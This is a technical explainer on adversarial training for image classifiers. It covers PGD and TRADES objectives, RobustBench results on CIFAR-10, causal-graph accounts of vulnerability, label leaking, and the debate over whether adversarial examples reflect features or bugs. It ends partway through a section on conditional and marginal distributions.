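# Causal models of adversarial training and the alignment of clean and adversarial data

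## Adversarial training and the causal vocabulary

Adversarial training fits a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, so that small deliberate changes to an input do not alter the label. During training, an algorithm perturbs each input to raise the network's error, and the network then learns from the perturbed version. Since the early 2020s, some researchers have described the method using causal models, which represent how data are generated and how they would change if someone altered part of that process. These researchers treat an attack as one such alteration, and hold that training works by making the classifier behave alike on attacked data and on ordinary, "clean" data.

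### Examples, budgets and attacks

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, though a person would still give it the original label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that "imperceptibly similar" is hard to define in practice. Researchers therefore usually use a perturbation budget ε instead, which is the largest change an attack may make, measured by a stated norm.

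Most of the scores in this field come from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values between 0 and 255. The usual budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. An attack may therefore change all 3,072 values, but none by more than 8. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8, and some use 0.031, which is about 7.9/255. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

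Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Four attacks recur:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of this kind, usually from a random starting point, and after each one pulls the result back inside the budget (PGD-20 takes 20 steps).
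- C&W, after Carlini and Wagner, works on the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the best wrong class, in place of the training loss.
- AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning and counts an input as robust only if it survives them all.

A network's measured robustness depends a good deal on the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that one CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Running PGD on the C&W loss gave 46.8%. Each figure under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack can only lower it. Papers still report most of these attacks side by side. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives results for FGSM,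 PGD-20, PGD-100, C&W and AutoAttack, with 8/255 as its default budget.

AutoAttack combines four attacks. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR are self-adjusting versions of PGD with different losses, FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops FAB as too weak to matter and tests on a quarter of the images, and its scores are about half a point above the official ones.

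### One step of PGD by hand

Suppose a classifier with two features computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3 and assigns the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). For the input x = (0.50, 0.30), which belongs to the positive class, z is 0.40 and the probability is 0.60, so the classifier is correct by a small margin. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.51.

Let ε = 0.10, so the attack must keep x₁ between 0.40 and 0.60 and x₂ between 0.20 and 0.40. Suppose the random start is (0.43, 0.32), where z = 0.20 and the loss is 0.60.

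1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −(1 − 0.55) × (2, −3), or about (−0.90, 1.35).
2. PGD keeps only the signs, (−1, +1). With a step size of 0.05 the point moves to (0.38, 0.37).
3. The first value now lies outside the budget, so the projection sets it back to 0.40. The second stays.

At (0.40, 0.37), z is −0.01 and the loss is 0.70, so the classifier has switched to the wrong class. One more step reaches the corner (0.40, 0.40), where z is −0.10, the lowest value possible within the budget. An ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier can shift z by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.10 × 5 = 0.50. That sum grows with the number of features, which helps explain how changes too small to see can add up over 3,072 values.

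### The two training objectives

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a problem with one optimisation inside another:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's parameters, (x, y) is an input and its label drawn from the clean distribution P(X,Y), and L is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, taken over every change δ within the budget to find the one that most increases the current model's loss. The expectation E averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce that average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero everywhere, no permitted attack could succeed.

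The training loop runs PGD on each batch and then updates θ on the perturbed images with their original labels. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points could still exist. The method fails when the inner attack is too weak. At large budgets, networks trained only on FGSM examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD.

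For the linear classifier the inner maximum has a formula. With labels written as y = ±1, the loss becomes

ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁))

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Every unit of weight now carries a charge of ε. If the two classes are equally common, a feature raises the average worst-case margin only when half the distance between its two class means exceeds ε. Features that are predictive but faint stop being worth using. For deep networks no comparable formula exists.

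The second objective, TRADES, comes from splitting the error. Zhang and colleagues observed that robust error equals natural error (mistakes on clean inputs) plus boundary error, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. They gave each part its own term. Write Q_θ(Y|x) for the label probabilities that the model outputs for x. In the form that most implementations use, the objective is

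min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ −log Q_θ(y|x) + (1/λ) · max_{‖x′−x‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(Q_θ(Y|x) ‖ Q_θ(Y|x′)) ]

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean input. The second penalizes the difference between the clean and perturbed predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) likewise describes the penalty as the maximum KL divergence between the two predictions. Because the penalty does not use the true label y, a model can reduce it to zero by making the same wrong prediction on the clean and perturbed inputs, and only the first term prevents this. The Mądry objective, by contrast, compares the perturbed prediction with the label and has no separate term for clean inputs.

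The weight 1/λ controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a small network (ResNet-18) on CIFAR-10, increasing it from 0.1 to 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 from 26.5% to 44.7% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.0% to 81.7%. A larger network with 1/λ = 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under PGD-20.

Zhang and colleagues motivate the trade-off with a toy problem in which inputs lie on a line and the label alternates between bands of width ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error and 100% robust error, while a classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and 50% robust error. The example is somewhat artificial because a shift of ε can move a point into a band with the other true label, so the perturbed inputs are not adversarial examples in the sense defined above. A norm budget only approximates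 human judgement, and the approximation fails in this problem.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack and also accepts lower figures when somebody finds an attack that does better against a particular model. These are selected CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 as of 2 April 2026, in per cent:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Under the best known attack |
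|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 94.78 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 | 44.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 | 53.08 |
| Highest entry from 2020 | 91.10 | 65.88 | 65.87 |
| MeanSparse (2024) | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Top-ranked entry (2024) | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |

The record is therefore 73.71%, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), whose network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed it first in June 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse first because it uses AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse adds an operation to the record network's internal activations, and an attack adapted to that operation lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's. Its gain under AutoAttack was therefore probably not real robustness.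 *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, gives this kind of over-adaptation to AutoAttack as its reason for welcoming adaptive attacks.

A score in the fifties was strong in 2019 and is now about average. Bunzel finds a mean of 53.44% over 98 CIFAR-10 models. He also finds that the robust models' clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points below that of ordinarily trained networks with the same or a similar architecture.

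The record is unlikely to reach 100%. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* fits scaling curves that level off, and reports that people also misclassified many of the perturbed images that its best network got wrong. Part of the remaining error comes from images that the attack has changed so much that their original label effectively no longer applies.

### Graphs, interventions and colliders

A causal model describes which variables go together, as a statistical model does, but also what would happen if somebody changed one of them. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with umbrellas: open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not stop the rain. The review treats adversarial attacks as tiny, targeted violations of the assumption that training and test data come from one distribution. Causal models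 suit such cases because they describe a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention.

A causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and contains no loops. Each variable Xᵢ has a structural equation, Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ are the variable's direct causes (its "parents") and Uᵢ is noise that is independent of the noise in the other equations. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the reverse.

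Suppose rain (R) falls on a lawn on 20% of nights. A timer runs a sprinkler (S) on 50% of nights, regardless of the weather. The lawn is wet in the morning (W) if either happened. The graph is R → W ← S, and the equation for the lawn is W := R or S.

A hard intervention replaces an equation with a constant. Spreading a tarpaulin over the grass sets W to "dry", written do(W = dry), and removes the arrows into W. The chance that it rained is still 20%. Finding the uncovered lawn dry, by contrast, proves that no rain fell. A soft intervention changes the equation but does not fix the value. If the owner puts up a canopy that stops the rain on half of the rainy nights, wetness still depends on rain and sprinkler, but by a new rule. Both interventions leave the equations for rain and sprinkler unchanged, which Schölkopf and colleagues generalize to the principle that changing one causal mechanism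 does not change the others.

The lawn is also a collider, a variable into which two arrows run. Rain and sprinkler are independent, so knowing whether the sprinkler ran doesn't normally change the chance of rain, but it does once the grass is known to be wet. The grass is wet on 60% of mornings, so the chance of rain given wet grass is 0.2/0.6, or one in three. That chance falls to one in five if the observer learns that the sprinkler ran, and rises to certainty if it did not. The two causes have become dependent because their common effect is known, even though neither acts on the other.

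Unlike knowing a common effect, which creates a dependence, knowing a common cause, or confounder, removes one. For example, the number of storks in a European country predicts its human birth rate. If economic development drives both, the link disappears among countries at the same level of development.

A photograph is a common effect too, because it depends on both the object in front of the camera and the lighting, texture and background. A classifier always conditions on the photograph, which makes the object statistically dependent on those other factors. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*, trace adversarial vulnerability to this dependence and treat the attack as a soft intervention.

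Adversarial training raises a network's robust accuracy from zero to nearly 74% at best, with some loss of accuracy on clean images. It may only push the decision boundary away from the data, as the derivation of TRADES suggests, or it may also change which properties of an image the network relies on. The scores are compatible with either, but the causal account depends on the second, stronger claim.

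## The attack as an intervention, and spurious dependence as the cause of vulnerability

*CausalAdv* begins with a causal graph of how an attacked photograph is produced. Algorithms can sometimes infer such a graph from data, but they struggle with high-dimensional data such as images, so Zhang and colleagues based theirs on general knowledge about photographs and attacks. Every arrow is therefore a disputable assumption, and the explanation of vulnerability depends on several of them.

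### The causal graph

The graph has seven variables: the content C, the style S, the clean photograph X, its label Y, the perturbation E, the attacked photograph X̃ and the parameters θ of the network under attack. They are connected as follows:

- C → X ← S. A photograph has countless causes. Zhang and colleagues put those that bear on the label, such as the kind of animal in front of the camera, into the content variable, and all the rest, such as the lighting, into the style variable. They assume that the two are independent.
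- C → Y. Content alone determines the label. Neither the style nor the photograph itself has an arrow to it.
- X → E, Y → E and θ → E. An attacker starts from a photograph, needs its label in order to know which answer to avoid, and computes the change from the network's parameters.
- X → X̃ ← E. The attacked photograph is the sum X + E.

The structural equation for the perturbation is

E := M(X, Y, θ, U_E)

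where M is the attack algorithm and U_E covers anything else that affects the result, such as PGD's random starting point. Interventions on E then produce both of the distributions that matter in adversarial training. The hard intervention do(E = 0) replaces the equation with zero, so that X̃ equals X and the data follow the clean distribution P(X,Y). A soft intervention leaves E dependent on its causes but substitutes a new mechanism, M_adv, which picks the worst change from the set B of permitted ones:

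E_adv = argmax_{E′ ∈ B} ℓ(h(X + E′; θ), Y)

Here h is the network and ℓ is the loss that the attacker tries to increase. Zhang and colleagues define the adversarial distribution P_θ(X̃,Y) as the outcome of this intervention. This distribution depends on θ, so it changes each time adversarial training updates the network.

For the two-feature linear classifier of the previous section, z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.3, with labels of ±1 and a budget of 0.10, the worst change is E_adv = (−0.10·Y, +0.10·Y). At this budget, the change depends only on the label and the signs of the two weights, not on X. For a deep network, the gradient varies from one photograph to the next, so the attack depends on all three causes.

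Removing arrows into E gives other families of attack. Without θ → E, the attacker uses only photographs and labels. Zhang and colleagues identify this case with black-box attacks, but the match is loose. AutoAttack's Square, a black-box attack, relies on the network's outputs, so its perturbations still depend on θ. The description fits attacks that are computed on a substitute network and then tried on the real target. Without X → E, a single perturbation has to work for every photograph, as in universal attacks. With neither Y → E nor θ → E, the perturbation depends only on the photograph and can probe how sensitive a network is near each input.

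### Label leaking

Adversarial training is supposed to teach a network to infer the label from the content, by the route Y ← C → X → X̃. But the attacker computes the perturbation E from the label, which creates a second route, Y → E → X̃. In the linear example, the first component of E is −0.10 times the label, so anyone who could isolate E would know Y without looking at the photograph.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found this effect in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, several years before *CausalAdv*. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network was much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. They called this effect label leaking, and defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the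 true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it.

They attribute the effect to one-step attacks changing the image so simply and predictably that a network can learn to recognise the change. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, which amounts to deleting Y → E. It also vanished with iterative attacks, although these do use the label. The arrow therefore makes leaking possible, but a network can exploit it only if the attack encodes the label in the image predictably enough.

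Label leaking is easy to overlook. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined an older adversarially trained classifier for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images, far too few to offset the errors the attack caused. They advise replacing the true label in the attack with the label to which the network assigns the highest probability. TRADES has no arrow from the true label to its inner attack, which compares two predictions instead.

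*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) complicates this explanation. The one-step attacks used in its training pushed CIFAR-10 images towards the class the network thought least likely, so the perturbations were made without the true label. The networks still did better on FGSM test images than on clean ones. The paper's explanation is that, for perturbations between about 1 and 3 on the 255-point scale, the gradient at the attacked image had become slightly negatively correlated with the gradient at the clean one. A longer step in the original direction then lowers the loss. Some apparent leaking may therefore come from attacks that overshoot rather than from the arrow Y → E.

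One-step training failed against iterative attacks on ImageNet, as it did on CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network with one-step least-likely-class attacks. At a budget of 16, its accuracy was 73.9% under the one-step attack but 1.5% under the iterative version.

### The argument for spurious dependence

From the graph, Zhang and colleagues derive an explanation of why networks are vulnerable in the first place. It has five steps:

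1. The photograph is a common effect of content and style. Conditioning on X opens the path S → X ← C → Y, so style and label become dependent although neither acts on the other.
2. One can split the label probabilities by style. For clean data, P(Y|X) = Σ_s P(s|X) P(Y|X,s), and for attacked data, P_θ(Y|X̃) = Σ_s P_θ(s|X̃) P_θ(Y|X̃,s).
3. An imperceptible perturbation cannot change style very much. It cannot, for example, give an object a different texture. The first factor in the sum therefore stays roughly the same.
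4. Any drastic difference between clean and attacked data must then lie in the second factor, P(Y|X,s), which describes how label and style go together in a given photograph.
5. A network that has fitted this association on clean data will fail when the association changes.

They conclude that excessive reliance on spurious dependence between label and style makes networks vulnerable. Their training method adds a term meant to keep that dependence the same on clean and attacked data.

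The second step is an identity of probability theory. Zhang and colleagues assume a discrete set of styles so that it is a sum rather than an integral. The other steps are less secure, and an example with two coins shows where they can fail.

### Two coins

Let the content C and the style S be independent fair coin flips, each with value 0 or 1, and let the label Y equal C.

Suppose first that the "photograph" is the sum, X = C + S. If X is 0 or 2, we know both coins. If X is 1, which happens half the time, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the style determines it, since S = 0 means Y = 1 and S = 1 means Y = 0. The dependence between style and label given X = 1 is therefore as strong as it can be. The formula in the second step gives P(Y=1|X=1) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

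Now let X = 2C + S. The four possible outcomes give X the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so we can always work out both coins from X. Someone who has seen X learns nothing more about the label from the style, so the dependence has vanished even though the graph is the same. An open path allows a dependence, but its strength is limited by how uncertain the label remains after seeing the photograph.

The dependence between Y and S given X, measured as conditional mutual information, cannot exceed H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the photograph is known. On CIFAR-10, the standard network in the RobustBench table classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly. By Fano's inequality, which uses the error rate to bound the uncertainty, H(Y|X) is then at most about 0.46 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a choice among ten equally common classes. A better classifier would lower this bound.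 Yet the same network has a robust accuracy of zero, and it is hard to see how such a limited dependence in the data could produce a complete failure by itself.

Adding an attacker to the example shows that the two things can come apart entirely. Let the attacker shift X by at most 0.3.

Dependence between style and label given X is neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability. With X = 2C + S there is no such dependence. A classifier that outputs 1 whenever its input exceeds 1.5 is always right, attacked or not. Another classifier could give the same outputs at the four whole numbers but the wrong output just beside each of them. It would also be perfect on clean data, but every attack on it would succeed. With X = C + S the dependence is at its maximum, but the classifier with the threshold at 1.5 scores 75%, the highest possible accuracy, on clean inputs and does equally well under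 attack.

The gap is in the fourth step. The formula shows where any difference between P(Y|X) and P_θ(Y|X̃) must lie, but not that a difference exists. With X = 2C + S, an attacked value of 2.3 still means that the label is 1. By definition, a person would still give an adversarial image its original label, but the model conditional Q_θ(Y|x) has changed.

A small attack can change the label probabilities of the data themselves through label leaking, because the perturbation depends on the label. In the earlier example X = C + S, suppose the attacker lowers X by 0.3 when the label is 1 and raises it by 0.3 when the label is 0, as FGSM would against a classifier whose score increases with X. Inputs with label 1 now lie at 0.7 and 1.7, and those with label 0 at 0.3 and 1.3. The ambiguous value 1 has split into 0.7, which occurs only with label 1, and 1.3, which occurs only with label 0, so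 P(Y|x) has moved from one half to certainty. Although style hasn't changed, a new classifier could now reach 100% accuracy on the attacked data, against 75% on clean data.

The arrow C → Y is also open to doubt. If annotators assign labels by looking at the photographs, the arrow into Y should come from X instead. The photograph is then the label's only cause, so style and label are independent given X, and the first step would fail outright.

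The argument is more convincing as a claim about networks than as a claim about data. A network may extract less about the content than the photograph contains, and so behave as if it had received C + S when the data provide 2C + S. It would then benefit from relying on style, whereas a network that extracted more of the content from the same photograph would not. This reading fits Zhang and colleagues' description of adversarial examples as "a model phenomenon rather than merely a human phenomenon". On this reading, though, the graph cannot establish the conclusion, because that requires examining what trained networks rely on.

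### Useful features that people cannot see

The best-known experiment on that question, which Zhang and colleagues cite in their support, comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. For two classes, with y = ±1:

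- a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0;
- it is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive under the worst permitted change to each image, so that E[inf_δ y·f(x+δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0;
- it is useful but non-robust if it correlates with the label on clean images and an attacker can destroy or reverse that correlation.

Suppose a faint pattern has an average strength of +0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other (before any scaling), and an attacker can shift it by 0.03. The attack can reduce the pattern's average agreement with the label from 0.02 to −0.01. One such pattern is nearly useless for predicting the label, but a network can add up thousands of them, and ordinary training does not discourage this.

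To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels all look wrong:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For every training image they chose a target class and perturbed the image slightly, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that this network would assign it to the target.
3. They replaced the original label with the target. A picture that still looks like a dog might now carry the label "horse".
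4. They trained a new network from scratch on the relabelled images, without any adversarial training, and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

If the perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10%. It scored 63.3% with random targets and 43.7% when every class had one fixed target. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the three scores were 87.9%, 64.4% and 96.6%.

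The lower figure is the stronger evidence. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that with random targets, the attack can make even robust features slightly informative. For example, a feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack might be able to move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack restores a weak one by raising the feature in every image labelled "cat" and lowering it in every image labelled "dog". Gabriel Goh, a commentator on the original paper, measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy. Fixed targets rule out this explanation. If all dogs are relabelled "horses", a network that relies on what the pictures visibly show will call every dog in the test set a horse, and its accuracy will be close to zero.

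Ilyas and colleagues infer that networks are vulnerable because they are sensitive to features that really do predict the label. In their view, adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because these features are inferior only by people's idea of which images look alike, not by anything in the data. They argue that this also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar faint patterns. When they trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, those that scored better on the clean test set were also fooled more often by adversarial examples from the original network.

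Zhang and colleagues think the experiment confirms that a network can do well by exploiting style and ignoring content. This conflicts with their own graph, in which style is independent of content and content determines the label. Style and label are therefore independent over the whole population of photographs, and a network that had learned from style alone would score 10% on clean test images. A network trained on the relabelled images scored 43.7%, so the perturbations must carry information about the content.

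There are two ways to repair this. First, the faint patterns may be part of the content, just as a cat's fur might leave a fine texture in the image that no person notices. The dependence is then genuine rather than spurious. Second, content and style may share a common cause, which *CausalAdv* excludes and some later graphs include. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the corresponding philosophical question of whether such features are real aspects of the world or artifacts. It mentions experiments in which people who looked at two kinds of adversarial images agreed with the machine's label more often than chance, so at least some of these features may be more visible than the theory assumes.

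Later work, such as *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), has looked for the same features outside everyday photographs. That paper defines non-robust features slightly more strictly, as features that correlate with a different class after the perturbation.

### Bugs as well as features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack need not touch any such feature. He trained one target network and ten others of the same architecture from different random starting points. His attack then lowered the sum of two losses:

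L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The first term pushes the target network f towards the wrong class t, and the second keeps the ten other networks fᵢ on the correct label y. Any pattern that all the networks recognise would raise the second term, so the attack has to find weaknesses specific to f.

At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of images, about as often as ordinary PGD (99.6%). But only 0.8% of its examples also fooled a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with the attack's examples, and a network trained on them scored 2.5% on the true test labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones. It had learned from the visible content of the images, as one would expect if the perturbations contained nothing useful.

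Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, have since replicated both results. The table gives accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images, in per cent:

| Training images | Ilyas and colleagues | Nakkiran (ℓ∞) | Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.3 | – | 94.1 |
| Ordinary attack, random targets | 63.3 | – | 62.0 |
| Ordinary attack, fixed targets | 43.7 | 23.7 | 33.4 |
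| Non-transferable attack, random targets | – | – | 11.3 |
| Non-transferable attack, fixed targets | – | 2.5 | 7.8 |

Engstrom and colleagues accepted Nakkiran's result but replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their thesis requires only that some do, because a network without any bugs would still be vulnerable through those. They also pointed out that networks learned nothing from examples that do not transfer, as their account of transfer predicts. I think these points are right, but I am less convinced by their claim that networks trained on the fixed-target images follow the invisible features more than the visible ones. Nakkiran's figures for ordinary PGD support this claim under an ℓ2 budget (33.2% on the true labels, 27.3% on the shifted ones) but not under an ℓ∞ budget, where the networks followed the visible features more (23.7%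 on the true labels, 40.4% on the shifted ones).

Nakkiran also built a dataset in which no direction is vulnerable. Its images are entirely black or entirely white, with a little random noise on each pixel, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel then flipped its prediction on almost every test image. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

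In the causal graph, colour is the content and pixel noise is the style, and the two are independent. Each image shows its colour plainly, so conditioning on the image creates no dependence between noise and label. The network became vulnerable because it memorised which noise patterns happened to accompany the wrong labels in its training set. This dependence between style and label exists only in those 10,000 images and in the network that fitted them, so the causal explanation is correct for the model but not for the data distribution.

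His other objection is that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. For every robust feature, there is another function that agrees with it on all the data but changes abruptly very near the data points, like the second coin classifier above. Every dataset therefore has non-robust features in the formal sense, and whether they matter depends on which functions a network tends to learn. Engstrom and colleagues partly agree, conceding that useful non-robust features may exist in the data without every architecture learning them.

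### How common each kind is

Crawford and colleagues estimated how many successful attacks change features that different networks share, and how many exploit a weakness of a single network. They trained four more networks in the same way as the target and measured how far an attack moved their average prediction. They divided this by the typical distance between clean images of the two classes involved. A score near 1 means that the other networks also predict a different class, so the attack has changed shared features. A score near 0 means that the attack barely affects the other networks, so it has exploited a weakness of the target, which the paper calls an adversarial bug.

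Against an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of the successful attacks scored below 0.10 at a budget of 3/255. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255, the budget most papers use. Bugs therefore occur mainly at very small budgets, and at 8/255 nearly all attacks on ordinary networks work through shared features. For an adversarially trained network, the share was 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuum between the two kinds of attack. The measure also depends on the assumption that networks with different random starts learn much the same features.

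A separate check supports the distinction. They took attacked images and applied the same random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time, while 85.7% of the non-transferable ones reverted to the correct label.

### Whether the features are real

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question the other half of the theory, that non-robust features are truly useful. They used a second construction from Ilyas and colleagues, which alters an unrelated image until a network's last internal layer responds as it would to a chosen training image, then gives the altered image the training image's label. The resulting dataset is non-robust if the network was trained normally and robust if it was adversarially trained.

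Li and colleagues trained networks on the robust and non-robust datasets with labels and by three methods that use none: matching altered versions of the same image (contrastive learning), filling in hidden patches, and removing noise. They fitted a linear classifier to each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reaches on natural images. On CIFAR-10 this ratio was at least 0.791 for the robust dataset under every method, but it fell to 0.307 for the non-robust dataset under the worst method. In the original experiments, which all used labels, the two datasets had similar ratios of 0.854 and 0.823. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training.

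The result is less damaging than the title suggests. Each image in the non-robust dataset still looks like the unrelated picture it started from, which has nothing to do with the image's label. Nothing in training without labels favors a faint pattern over the plainly visible object. The low score shows that the patterns are faint, and perhaps that networks learn them only when trained with labels. The patterns still predict the labels of clean test images, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues mean by "useful".

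Li and colleagues also tested the robust dataset. Ilyas and colleagues had reported that ordinary training on this dataset yields a fairly robust network, and took this as evidence that vulnerability comes from the data. But under AutoAttack at 4/255, Li and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 12.37% for one network trained with labels and 0.23% for one trained with the contrastive method. They infer that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust, and that part of the weakness lies in the model.

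Crawford and colleagues found the same gap but explain it differently. Their network trained on robust images had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. If the cause were some other weakness that robust features don't protect against, most of the successful attacks should have been bugs, yet only 9.6% of them scored below 0.10. The network still used non-robust features, although its training images came from a network that largely did not. Crawford and colleagues suggest that robust features are themselves composed of many non-robust ones, so a network can learn the components without learning the robust feature they form. If so, a dataset does not determine which features a network will learn from it.

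Adversarial training seems to change those features. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest perturbation that shifts the features shared by similarly trained networks. It averaged 0.013 per pixel value (about 3/255) for ordinary networks and 0.051 (about 13/255) for adversarially trained ones. They compared this with sharpness-aware minimization, which perturbs the network's weights during training instead of its inputs. That method made bugs much rarer, but the average perturbation was still 0.013. A method can therefore make bugs rarer without changing which features a network relies on, while adversarial training appears to make bugs rarer and also change those features.

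The reason it does so is less certain. Based on small models that learn to reproduce their inputs, *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) hypothesizes that training drops non-robust features because each feature an attacker can flip adds to the loss, and because non-robust features interfere more with the others that share the network's limited internal space. Dropping them can help even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) finds unmodified test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors on these images to non-robust features that point to the wrong class.

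## Conditional and marginal distributions

An attack might change the relation between images and labels, or it might only find inputs where a network gets that relation wrong. These possibilities involve different probability distributions, which are easy to confuse because P(Y|X), P_θ(Y|X̃) and Q_θ(Y|x) all give the probability of a label for an input.

### The distributions

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels is a product of two factors:

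P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) is the input marginal, or how common each input is with labels ignored. P(y|x) is the conditional, or how often each label goes with that input. Attacked data have the same two factors, and an attack can alter either of them. Arguments about robustness involve the following distributions:

- The data conditional, P(Y|X), gives the label frequencies among clean inputs of a given value.
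- The adversarial conditional, P_θ(Y|X̃), gives the label frequencies among attacked inputs. Each attacked input carries the label of the clean input it came from.
- The model conditional, Q_θ(Y|x), is what the network outputs for x, clean or attacked. An attack leaves this function alone and looks for inputs at which its value is wrong.
- The input marginals, P(X) and P_θ(X̃), describe clean and attacked inputs without their labels.
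- The predicted-label marginal is the share of each label among the network's answers on a set of inputs.

Neither the Mądry objective nor the TRADES penalty directly compares P(Y|X) with P_θ(Y|X̃).

### Why matching marginals proves little

Suppose that half of a set of images are night scenes with a brightness of 0.40 and half are day scenes with a brightness of 0.60. A network classifies them all correctly, but it wrongly outputs "day" at 0.41 and "night" at 0.59. A small attack shifts the brightness of every image by 0.01, to these misclassified values. A large attack shifts it by 0.20, so that the two classes swap brightness values. In both cases the images keep their original labels.

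| | Clean data | Small attack | Large attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of images labelled "night" | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Brightness of images labelled "day" | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Predicted labels, night/day | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
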